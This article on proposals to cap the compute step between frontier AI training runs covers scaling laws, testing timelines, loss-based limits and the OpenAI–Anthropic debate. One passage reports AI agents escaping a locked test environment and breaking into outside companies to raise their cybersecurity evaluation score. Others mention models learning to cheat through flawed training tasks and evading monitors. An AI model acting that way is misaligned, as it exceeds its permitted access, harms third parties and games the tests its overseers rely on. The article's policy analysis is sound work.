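# Limiting the Compute Jump Between Successive Frontier AI Training Runs

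## What a limit on step size is and why it was proposed

A step limit caps the size of an AI developer's next large training run at a set multiple of the last run whose model the developer has tested. The multiple is called the step ratio, written r. With a ratio of 4, a developer whose last tested model took one unit of computation may use up to four units on the next, and must test that model before using sixteen. The limit is meant to let tests detect dangerous abilities while they are still weak. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a numerical limit in 2022, and OpenAI's leaders suggested related limits in 2023. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies raised the question again by asking for tools to control the speed of AI development.

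### Training runs, compute and scaling laws

In a training run, a developer repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the model performs well on a large body of data. A frontier run produces a frontier model, which *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) loosely defines as one that comes close to or exceeds the average ability of the best existing models and differs from other models in scale, design or resulting mix of abilities. Researchers understand these models less well than their predecessors because they are new.

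Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text or other data. Developers track its progress with the pretraining loss, the average error of its predictions on data it has not seen. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this loss as a measure of how well a raw pretrained model compresses the information in text. The second stage, post-training, teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest assistants. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Kaplan points out that the pretraining loss does not measure what models learn in this stage.

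Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For pretraining, engineers commonly estimate it as six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). Training a one-trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² × 2×10¹³ = 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to the size of a run. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of Chinchilla, a language model that had a quarter as many parameters as the earlier Gopher but used similar training compute.

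*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) estimated that frontier training compute had doubled roughly every six months, or quadrupled each year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says the compute used in training runs could still grow fivefold a year even if the largest computing clusters take longer to build. The 2024 paper also recommended counting only pretraining, because scaling laws describe that stage and because a regulator would otherwise have to measure again after each round of fine-tuning. Post-training has since become a much larger part of the work, so what to count is an open question again. The candidates include effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms, and the model's loss.

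A scaling law is an observed relationship between a model's performance and the size of its training run. When a developer multiplies compute by some factor, and increases model size and data along with it, the part of the loss that training can still remove falls by roughly the same percentage regardless of how much compute the developer started with. Going from 1 unit of compute to 3 should reduce that part of the loss by about the same percentage as going from 100 to 300. This is why a step limit is stated as a ratio rather than a fixed number of additional operations.

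The regularity holds for the loss but much less reliably for any one skill. According to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), scale predictably improves performance on the training objective, while particular capabilities may change unexpectedly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* supplied the standard term, "emergent", for an ability that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it.

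Some researchers answered that many of these jumps come from how tests are scored. On a sum with a five-digit answer, a model that gets each digit right half the time is fully correct in about 3% of attempts (0.5⁵), while one that gets each digit right 90% of the time is fully correct in 59% (0.9⁵). A test that credits only exact answers therefore shows a leap where a test that scores each digit shows steady improvement. This dispute, from 2022 and 2023, matters for step limits because better tests will reveal a dangerous skill early if the leaps are artifacts of scoring, but even a small step may bring a surprise if some of them are real.

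Many developers already run such tests under a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. For example, if an evaluation shows that a model could give serious help with a biological weapon, the developer must have certain security and misuse protections in place. But if a single training run takes a model from well below a threshold to well above it, the developer won't learn that it needs the safeguards until it already has the model. A step limit is meant to let the developer find this out earlier.

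### The argument for small steps

The case for a step limit rests on four premises.

1. Capabilities grow with the scale of training.
2. Tests can detect a dangerous capability while it is only partly formed.
3. If steps are small enough, the first model in which tests detect the capability is still too weak to do severe harm with it.
4. The developer can build adequate safeguards before taking the next step.

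Together they imply that a developer who keeps to small steps will have its safeguards before it has a dangerous model.

Let D be the scale at which tests first detect a capability and H the scale at which it becomes dangerous. The ratio H/D is the warning margin. Suppose the step ratio r is no larger than H/D. The run that follows the last one below D must then be smaller than r × D, and therefore smaller than H. This means the developer cannot skip the range in which tests can detect the capability but it is not yet dangerous.

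Suppose D is 1×10²⁶ FLOP and H is 5×10²⁶, which gives a margin of 5, and the last tested run used 0.9×10²⁶. With r = 3, the next run can use at most 2.7×10²⁶, where tests detect the capability in time. With r = 10, it can use up to 9×10²⁶, which is well past the point of danger.

Nobody knows D or H beforehand, and both vary by capability, so a cautious rule has to fit the narrowest gap between D and H among the capabilities that matter. The limit also protects only the first step past D. Another threefold step, from 2.7×10²⁶ to 8.1×10²⁶, would go beyond H. Preventing that step depends on whether the developer acts on the warning, since a limit that requires only testing, whatever the results, would permit it.

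Each premise can fail separately. "Choosing the quantity to limit" examines whether capabilities follow scale and, if so, which measure of scale they follow. "Testing the model at each step" covers detection, and "Choosing how large a step to allow" covers the width of the warning margin. "Working out how much testing time a limit buys" examines whether a developer would have enough time to build safeguards.

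### Four rules that are easy to confuse

In public debate, people often confuse a step limit with an absolute compute cap, a waiting period or a requirement to test at intervals. The table applies each rule to the same developer, whose last tested run used 10²⁶ FLOP. The numbers are illustrative.

| Rule | What it restricts | What the developer may do next |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute compute cap of 5×10²⁶ FLOP | The largest run allowed at all | Go to 5×10²⁶ in one jump, and never further |
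| Step limit of 3x | Growth from one tested run to the next | Go to 3×10²⁶, then, after testing, to 9×10²⁶, with no final ceiling |
| Waiting period of six months | The time before the next run or use | Start a run of any size once six months have passed |
| Duty to test at intervals | When tests must take place | Start a run of any size now, and test along the way |

The compute thresholds in existing law impose duties on developers of large models, but they don't cap the size of a training run or limit how quickly a developer can scale up. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

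A duty to test comes closest to a step limit in practice. A developer can save checkpoints (copies of the model partway through training) and test one each time the run's compute triples. If the rule also requires the developer to pause until the results are in, it works much like a step limit within a single run. Otherwise, the run continues while the evaluators work.

A step limit alone also doesn't restrict how fast training compute grows over time. A developer that finishes its tests in a week may take the next threefold step as soon as it has the chips. Adding a waiting period limits the growth rate. For example, if threefold steps must be at least a year apart, compute can grow at most threefold a year. Some proposals set such a rate directly. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, concerns a yearly increase of 0.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about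 1.6. One participant argued for a limit slightly above the pace of chip improvement, because a lower one would leave a constant large overhang, meaning unused computing power that developers could quickly draw on once the limit ended.

### From the Berkeley guidance to the July 2026 letter

The threefold figure comes from text on catastrophic risks that a group at Berkeley offered to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2022, when NIST was drafting its AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) suggests that developers consider raising the compute for the largest models "by not more than three times between each increment", with tests after each one. The paper argues that developers often cannot predict what a model will be able to do or how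 it will fail, and that smaller increments give testers more chances to notice an emergent property when it is only partly there and a response is easier. It also concedes that detecting hazardous emergent capabilities may become harder or even impossible as systems become more advanced.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) keeps the threefold increment from the earlier version and strengthens the wording from "consider increasing" to "increase". It adds a second benefit, that modest steps help a developer predict how a larger model will perform, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The profile also lists incremental scale-up as an example of the controls it treats as a baseline expectation.

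Even so, this guidance is weaker than a limit. The profile gives the figure of three only as an example, with no calculation to support it. It also calls for especially heavy probing and stress-testing for an unusually large increment, which implies that some developers will take one. The guidance is voluntary, although Barrett and colleagues observed in 2022 that courts or insurers might come to treat reasonable use of the NIST framework as part of due care.

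In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, proposed that developers study weaker models before a frontier run, forecast the larger model's results, and repeat the evaluations at regular intervals during training. If the results were worrying, one possible response was "careful scaling", in which a developer not confident that it could train a safe model at the planned scale could train a smaller or otherwise weaker one. Worrying results could also justify delaying a run or pausing it midway. The proposal sets no ratio between successive runs, and developers hold back only after someone has seen a problem. The Berkeley increment applies before anyone has seen one, so it protects better against surprises but is more expensive when no danger exists.

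OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which chief executive Sam Altman published in February 2023, suggested that the leading developers may at some point need to agree to limit how fast the compute used to train new models grows. It used AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean systems generally smarter than humans. Altman's argument extended beyond testing. He wrote that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write regulation.

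In May, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever returned to the idea in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They proposed that leading developers might agree to limit growth in frontier *capability* to a certain rate per year, backed by a new international organization. Within three months, the proposed limit had shifted from compute to capability, which is closer to the source of the risk but much harder to measure. They seem to have recognized this difficulty, since they wrote that tracking compute and energy use might make international oversight practical. Neither text gave a figure for the limit.

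In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023. In his view, nobody could say what to do with the extra time, because models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling systems that could. He now believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. His objection to the earlier proposals applies more to a pause than to a step limit, because researchers keep studying the same models under a pause, whereas a step limit gives them a somewhat stronger one at each stop.

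Events in the summer of 2026 changed the mood. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that he later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

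A week after the disclosure, on July 28, employees of the leading developers published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building frontier models and including Amodei. By the next day there were more than 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Reuters reported that they asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They explained that they were turning to government because society may need "the option to buy time", but competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone (Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to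 prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*).

The request was for tools and left the choice of rule to others. The first detailed response, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, appeared the following week. It gave four main options, none of them a step limit: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for outside customers and for safety research, a delay of perhaps nine months before companies may use a new model for AI research, and a ceiling on assessed risk. In November, the policy writer Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one yet knew what pacing meant or how to implement it.

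The same month, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a rule similar to the Berkeley increment. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that he wants developers to commit to common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and to cross them only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior has reached a concrete milestone. His limits are fixed points on a scale of loss instead of multiples of the last run's compute, and developers would have to make progress in safety before crossing them, whereas the Berkeley proposal required only a round of tests.

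## Working out how much testing time a limit buys

The Berkeley group gave no calculation for its threefold figure. The time any ratio leaves between runs is easy to calculate, and depends as much on how fast a developer's computing power grows as on the ratio itself.

### The interval between runs

Suppose a developer's training compute grows g-fold a year. After t years it has grown by a factor of gᵗ, so the developer can afford a run r times larger than its last one when gᵗ = r. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the interval between runs:

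t = ln r / ln g years

*Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated on November 5, 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threefold step takes ln 3 / ln 5 = 1.10 / 1.61 = 0.68 years, or 8.2 months. Another Epoch AI summary gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold a year, which the third column uses.

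| Step ratio | Months between runs at 5x a year | Months if growth is 6x or 4x a year | Steps in a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5.2 | 4.6 or 6.0 | 7 |
| 3x | 8.2 | 7.4 or 9.5 | 5 |
| 4x | 10.3 | 9.3 or 12.0 | 4 |
| 10x | 17.2 | 15.4 or 19.9 | 2 |

Smaller steps therefore mean more tests with less time for each, but the same total testing time. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of xAI's Grok 4 at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. A developer that started there and increased its training compute fivefold a year would reach a hundred times as much, 5×10²⁸ FLOP, in 2.9 years, whether it took seven small steps or two large ones.

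Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, point out that a rule slows AI development only if it reduces an input, such as compute or labor, or makes developers use their inputs less efficiently. If a developer can finish each run and its tests before the next chips arrive, a step limit alone slows development only through the compute that the extra runs use up.

The time between steps depends heavily on the growth rate, g. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses two estimates of growth in total AI compute, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold a year. These cover the whole industry rather than the largest runs, but as values of g they would put threefold steps 10.8 and 7.2 months apart. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on compute is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Their computing power is probably growing faster,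 since each dollar buys more performance every year, but some of the spending goes to serving customers.

The top developers' computing power may grow more slowly in future. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is rising only 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI says Anthropic and OpenAI have grown faster than the world's supply because they had the revenue and funding to do so. Once the top developers hold a much larger share of the total, their growth will depend more directly on chip production. At 2.5-fold a year, threefold steps would be 14 months apart. Testers would then have more time because of the chip supply rather than the limit.

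The table overstates the intervals for two reasons. First, computing power grows in large jumps. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, and when it opens, its owner may be able to do a run many times larger than the last. A developer with 27 times its previous compute could take three threefold steps in a row, delayed only by its own test schedule.

Algorithms are also improving. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given result falls about threefold a year, with a range of twofold to sixfold. Combined with fivefold growth in raw compute, that makes effective compute grow about fifteenfold a year. A threefold step in raw compute takes 8.2 months, and effective compute rises about 6.4-fold in that time. If the rule limited effective compute to threefold steps instead, the runs would be 4.9 months apart.

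Even these figures may be out of date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined OpenAI's results for 13 models on a fixed set of the company's own code. The models' loss on that code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. If that pace reflects real gains in ability, an interval calculated from raw compute overstates how long testers have before a much stronger model appears.

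### Adding a minimum interval

A step limit combined with a minimum of T years between runs caps yearly growth at:

r^(1/T)

With a six-month minimum, T is 0.5 and the cap is r². Twofold steps allow 4x growth a year, threefold steps 9x and fourfold steps 16x. Epoch AI now reports growth of 5x a year, so only the twofold rule would bind, and only slightly. It would stretch the interval between steps from 5.2 months to 6. A hundredfold rise would then take seven steps and 3.5 years instead of 2.9. If the true growth rate is at the low end of Epoch AI's range, even this rule wouldn't slow anyone down.

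A minimum interval slows the long-run trend only if it is longer than ln r / ln g, which is currently 8.2 months for threefold steps and 10.3 months for fourfold steps. A shorter minimum is still useful because it stops a developer who has just opened a large data center from taking several steps within weeks.

### How long runs use up the interval

The interval in the formula is the time from one point in a training run to the same point in the next, such as from finish to finish. Training may take up most of that time. Epoch AI studied 38 large language models released after 2020 and found that training time for frontier models had grown about 1.4-fold a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5).

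A training run is only worth extending up to a point, because a developer that starts later gets better chips and algorithms. For a fixed finishing date, it has to weigh a longer run against a more efficient one. If efficiency improves at a continuous rate k, the results of a run of length L ending on that date are proportional to L × e^(−kL), which is greatest when L = 1/k. Epoch AI's central estimates are a threefold yearly gain from algorithms and 1.35-fold from hardware, or about 4.05-fold together. That makes k = ln 4.05 = 1.40 and the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's own median. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach this length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

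Working back from that date at 1.4-fold a year gives runs of about seven and a half months at the end of 2026. This is an extrapolation, and a developer can shorten a run by using more chips. But if it is roughly right, and the developer must finish testing one model before it starts training the next, a threefold limit leaves less than a month for tests at today's growth rate of fivefold a year (8.2 − 7.5 = 0.7 months). A fourfold limit leaves almost three months. A twofold limit leaves no time for tests and does slow growth, because even the training run takes longer than the chips for the next step take to arrive.

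A long run also spends months beyond the scale of any model the developer has tested. If training proceeds at a steady speed, a run r times larger than the last passes the last tested model's scale after 1/r of its length. With a threefold step, two thirds of the run is beyond that scale, which is five months of a run lasting seven and a half months. With a tenfold step, it is nearly seven months. Better algorithms make the run pass the last tested model sooner.

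Once training runs stop getting longer, one source of compute growth disappears. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training. Dividing the current fivefold yearly growth by 1.4 to remove the effect of longer runs leaves about 3.6-fold. At that rate, threefold steps would be 10.4 months apart, unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

### How much time testers actually get

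Even the 5.2 months between twofold steps looks long compared with the time outside testers have had. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing periods that developers and testers had published up to April 2026. An AI model did the research, and miclchen spot-checked it. The table gives a selection. METR and SecureBio are independent evaluators, and the UK AI Security Institute is a government body.

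| Model | Release | Outside tester | Testing or access time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

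Many companies disclose no testing period, so these cases may not be typical. The longest periods in a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, were somewhat better. OpenAI had given an outside tester two to three weeks of continuous access, Google DeepMind three to five, and xAI, by its own account, more than five. By July 2026, some testers said they had days where they used to have weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage cap.

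Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluation methods and serious risks. Those four weeks would fit five times into the interval between twofold steps. Of the periods in the table, only METR's three weeks with GPT-5 comes close. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behavior, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments it needed would have taken a significant amount of time.

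So testers have lacked access to models more than they have lacked time. A step limit doesn't give them more access, because a developer could wait eight months for its chips and still hand the model to testers only in the final week.

Testing before public release can also come too late to prevent harm. The Future of Life Institute found that outside tests of GPT-5 ended after OpenAI had deployed the model broadly within the company, while xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai reported finishing their outside tests before broad internal deployment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the developer with the same access as employees.

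Such work takes longer. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, which examines whether models might act against users and whether safeguards would catch them, runs for four months. That is about half the interval between threefold steps, and far longer than the time left if training fills most of that interval. Time alone isn't enough. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent a definite finding.

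### What a step limit must be paired with

The most direct remedy is a guaranteed minimum time for testing, counted from the day testers receive the finished model to the day the next run starts. A minimum gap between the starts of successive runs would not work. If each run takes seven and a half months, a six-month minimum would expire before there was a finished model to test, and the developer could start the next run after one day of tests.

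A gap of t years after a run of L years caps annual growth at r^(1/(L + t)). With threefold steps and runs of seven and a half months, one month of testing would hold growth to about 4.7-fold a year and two months to about 4.0-fold, both a little below today's fivefold rate. With fourfold steps, a developer could test for two months without slowing down. Anthropic has already accepted a similar delay by deciding to put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, separately from a 14-day wait before it uses new models to improve later ones (Parekh 2026, *AI*).

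A gap between runs doesn't address the months of training beyond the last tested scale. The rule also needs to require tests of checkpoints during those months, and before the developer uses a checkpoint widely in-house. Testers need enough access to get meaningful results, and the developer has to stop training if those results justify it.

It is harder to say in advance how long the developer should then wait. Amodei describes pacing as giving companies adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators time to confirm that they have. Four weeks may be enough to find a dangerous capability, but the formulas don't estimate how long it takes to build a defense against it. After a warning, the developer should therefore wait at least the minimum interval and take the next step only once the safeguards work.

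## Choosing the quantity to limit

A threefold limit means little unless the rule specifies which quantity may triple. The intervals calculated above use raw operations, which are the easiest to count. But a developer with better methods gets a stronger model from the same number of operations, and a developer can also get one without a new large run by giving an old pretrained model more reinforcement learning. The main alternatives are effective compute, pretraining loss and a capability index. Each is closer than the one before it to measuring what a model can do, but harder for an outsider to check.

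### Training compute

A developer can estimate operations from a model's parameters and tokens, or count them from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. *Training Compute Thresholds* calculates that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs 1.9×10²⁰ operations in a week at top speed. Ten thousand A100s running for 100 days at 40% of that speed would perform about 1.1×10²⁵ operations.

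The developer can estimate the number of operations used in training before a run starts, and a cloud provider can confirm it without learning how the model works. A developer that reduces this number to avoid regulation will also normally end up with a weaker model. For these reasons, the 2024 paper recommended compute as a first filter for deciding which models regulators should examine. It advised against using compute alone to decide which safeguards a model needs, because compute is a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk. A step limit relies on compute more heavily than a filter does, since it uses compute to determine whether a run may go ahead.

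Evidence from 2026 makes that reliance harder to defend. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on a December post by Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took far fewer. Grok 4 took an estimated 5×10²⁶ in 2025. Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research, but a developer's best model need not come from its largest run. Suppose the largest tested run used 5×10²⁶ operations and the best recent models used 5×10²⁵. A threefold limit would then allow a run of 1.5×10²⁷, thirty times the compute used for the best recent models.

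The easiest way around a compute limit is to move work outside the counted run. A developer could have one model write training data for the next, or train a large model and a smaller one to imitate it. The EU's AI Act addresses part of this problem in a recital, a passage that explains how to read the law, by counting the compute used for pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning together.

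Unlike a fixed threshold, a step limit has the further weakness that a developer can raise it by wasting operations, because the next allowance is a multiple of the last tested run. A developer could use 9×10²⁶ operations to train a small, weak model, pass the tests easily and claim the right to a run of 2.7×10²⁷. The baseline should therefore be the run behind the most capable model tested so far, even if a larger run exists. That would also close the thirtyfold gap in the previous example.

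### Effective compute

Effective compute corrects for better methods. It is the compute that an older, fixed method would have needed for the same result:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

A developer that doubles its raw compute and uses methods three times as efficient increases its effective compute sixfold. A fourfold limit on raw compute would allow that run, but a fourfold limit on effective compute would not, because with those methods raw compute could grow by only a third.

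Nobody can count efficiency directly, so developers infer it from results, usually from the loss. The developer first trains a series of models of increasing size with the older method and fits a curve to their losses:

loss = F + k × C^(−α)

Here C is compute, and k and α are fitted constants. F is the floor, the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because some of any text is unpredictable. The rest of the loss is the excess loss. The developer then measures the new model's loss on the same text and finds the compute at which the old curve reaches that value. This is the new model's effective compute.

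With an illustrative exponent α of 0.05, doubling compute multiplies the excess loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, a cut of 3.4%. Fourfold compute cuts it by 6.7% and tenfold by 10.9%. The sixfold step above would cut it by 8.6%, whatever mix of chips and better methods produced the step.

Inferring effective compute from loss with a scaling curve magnifies errors. With an exponent of 0.05, the step in effective compute is the ratio of the two excess losses raised to the twentieth power, so a 1% error in that ratio becomes a 22% error in the step. The estimate of the floor, which is subtracted from each loss to get the excess, matters even more. If a developer's loss falls from 0.80 to 0.76, the step is about 8x with a floor of 0.40 (the excess falls from 0.40 to 0.36) but about 87x with a floor of 0.60 (the excess falls from 0.20 to 0.16). A developer would fit the floor and the exponent together,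 which narrows the gap, but two competent teams could still disagree about whether a run had broken a threefold limit.

Estimates of algorithmic progress across the industry are just as uncertain. The central figure used above was threefold a year, with a range from twofold to sixfold. If raw compute tripled in a year, effective compute would grow sixfold at the low end of that range and eighteenfold at the high end. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark scores and obtained estimates "higher, but broadly consistent with prior work". Annual gains may have grown since. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks that more efficient use of compute accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. A rule would need a figure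 for each developer, however, and only the developer has the data.

*Training Compute Thresholds* adds that effective compute tracks risk only as well as the performance measure used to calculate it, and that researchers have not agreed on which measure to use or when in a model's life to take it. A developer could therefore understate a model's effective compute by choosing a reference text on which its new methods help least, or by reporting the efficiency gain it saw in small models when the gain in large ones was bigger.

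### Pretraining loss

A rule could skip the conversion into compute and limit the loss itself. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that a developer calculates the loss by running the model on a text, taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next, and averaging the results. If a model gave one token a probability of 0.5 and the next 0.25, the two values are 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is 1.04. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here 2.8, which means the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

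OpenAI has tracked this number privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, the company has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

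Pachocki (2026) published these figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to argue for loss as a shared measure. He thinks modern AI gets most of its intelligence from training to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly harness that intelligence. He therefore expects loss to track general ability even if AI systems take over much of the research. He also expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which ones, and developers may not be testing for them today.

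The milestone developers must reach before crossing his first limit could be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He hopes that further limits on loss would follow, each with its own safety condition. A practical advantage of limiting loss is that it falls gradually during training, so a developer can watch it and stop the run at the limit.

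Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki himself acknowledges:

- Different developers' losses are hard to compare.
- Loss is detached from evaluations on which anyone could act. A value of 0.70 does not tell a regulator whether the model could help someone build a weapon.
- It leaves out progress made after pretraining.
- The floor is unknown.

They think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for comparing developers. They are not very concerned about the unknown floor or the lack of a link to evaluations, because these mainly affect the decision about when to slow down, and they believe that time has already come. That reasoning is adequate for a pause, but a step limit also requires deciding how large each step may be, and the size of the gap between 0.76 and 0.70 matters a great deal for that decision.

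Average loss per token can't be compared directly across developers, even on a shared dataset, because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its average loss and makes its models appear closer to any fixed limit. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If the first company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the second into 1,600, their average losses are 0.92 and 0.75, so a limit of 0.80 would stop only the second company. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the discrepancy, and several OpenAI employees quickly replied that such adjustments were not hard.

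### Kaplan's reply

On December 4 Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in return, and gave three reasons why loss alone is a poor basis for a limit.

His main objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. As evidence, he compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an AI-written Japanese summary of his post.

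| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had nearly equal losses, but o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, scored 15.5 points higher. A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

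OpenAI's longer record supports him. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Most of the progress over that period came from post-training and reasoning, so a step limit on loss would hardly have affected OpenAI.

Kaplan also argues that developers could, with almost no effort, make the loss look worse without weakening the model, for example by changing the training setup.

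His remaining objection is that if a rule caps only pretraining, companies will put more into reinforcement learning, and "that may be a more dangerous path", as The Rupture Brief quotes the post. In reinforcement learning, a badly designed task can teach a model to cheat. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A cap on pretraining would free chips for reinforcement learning, but developers already have strong reasons to expand it, so how much the cap would add to the danger is uncertain.

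Kaplan would track three things besides loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He wants to combine these measures with Amodei's suggestion that companies wait for a period before using a frontier model to develop its successors. Kaplan disagrees with Pachocki less than it may seem, because OpenAI proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan names other measurements and uses existing models to show how badly a limit on loss alone could go wrong.

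### How a developer could inflate its loss

Larsen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its loss would be infinite, because it assigns zero probability to some tokens that occur in the test. An inspector would notice that trick at once, but a subtler one can also raise the loss substantially. If a model assigns a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to one token in every thousand, those tokens alone add 0.046 to its average loss, which is more than the difference in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

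Larsen and colleagues therefore want competent technical auditors, who would read the training code and data and train the model a little further to bring out any ability the developer had hidden. Even these auditors may face cases with no clear answer. A developer might switch to predicting several tokens at once, or to filling in missing words, because the method works better, and the model's loss on ordinary next-token prediction would rise. The developer might also train on data that raises the loss in a way a little further training cannot undo.

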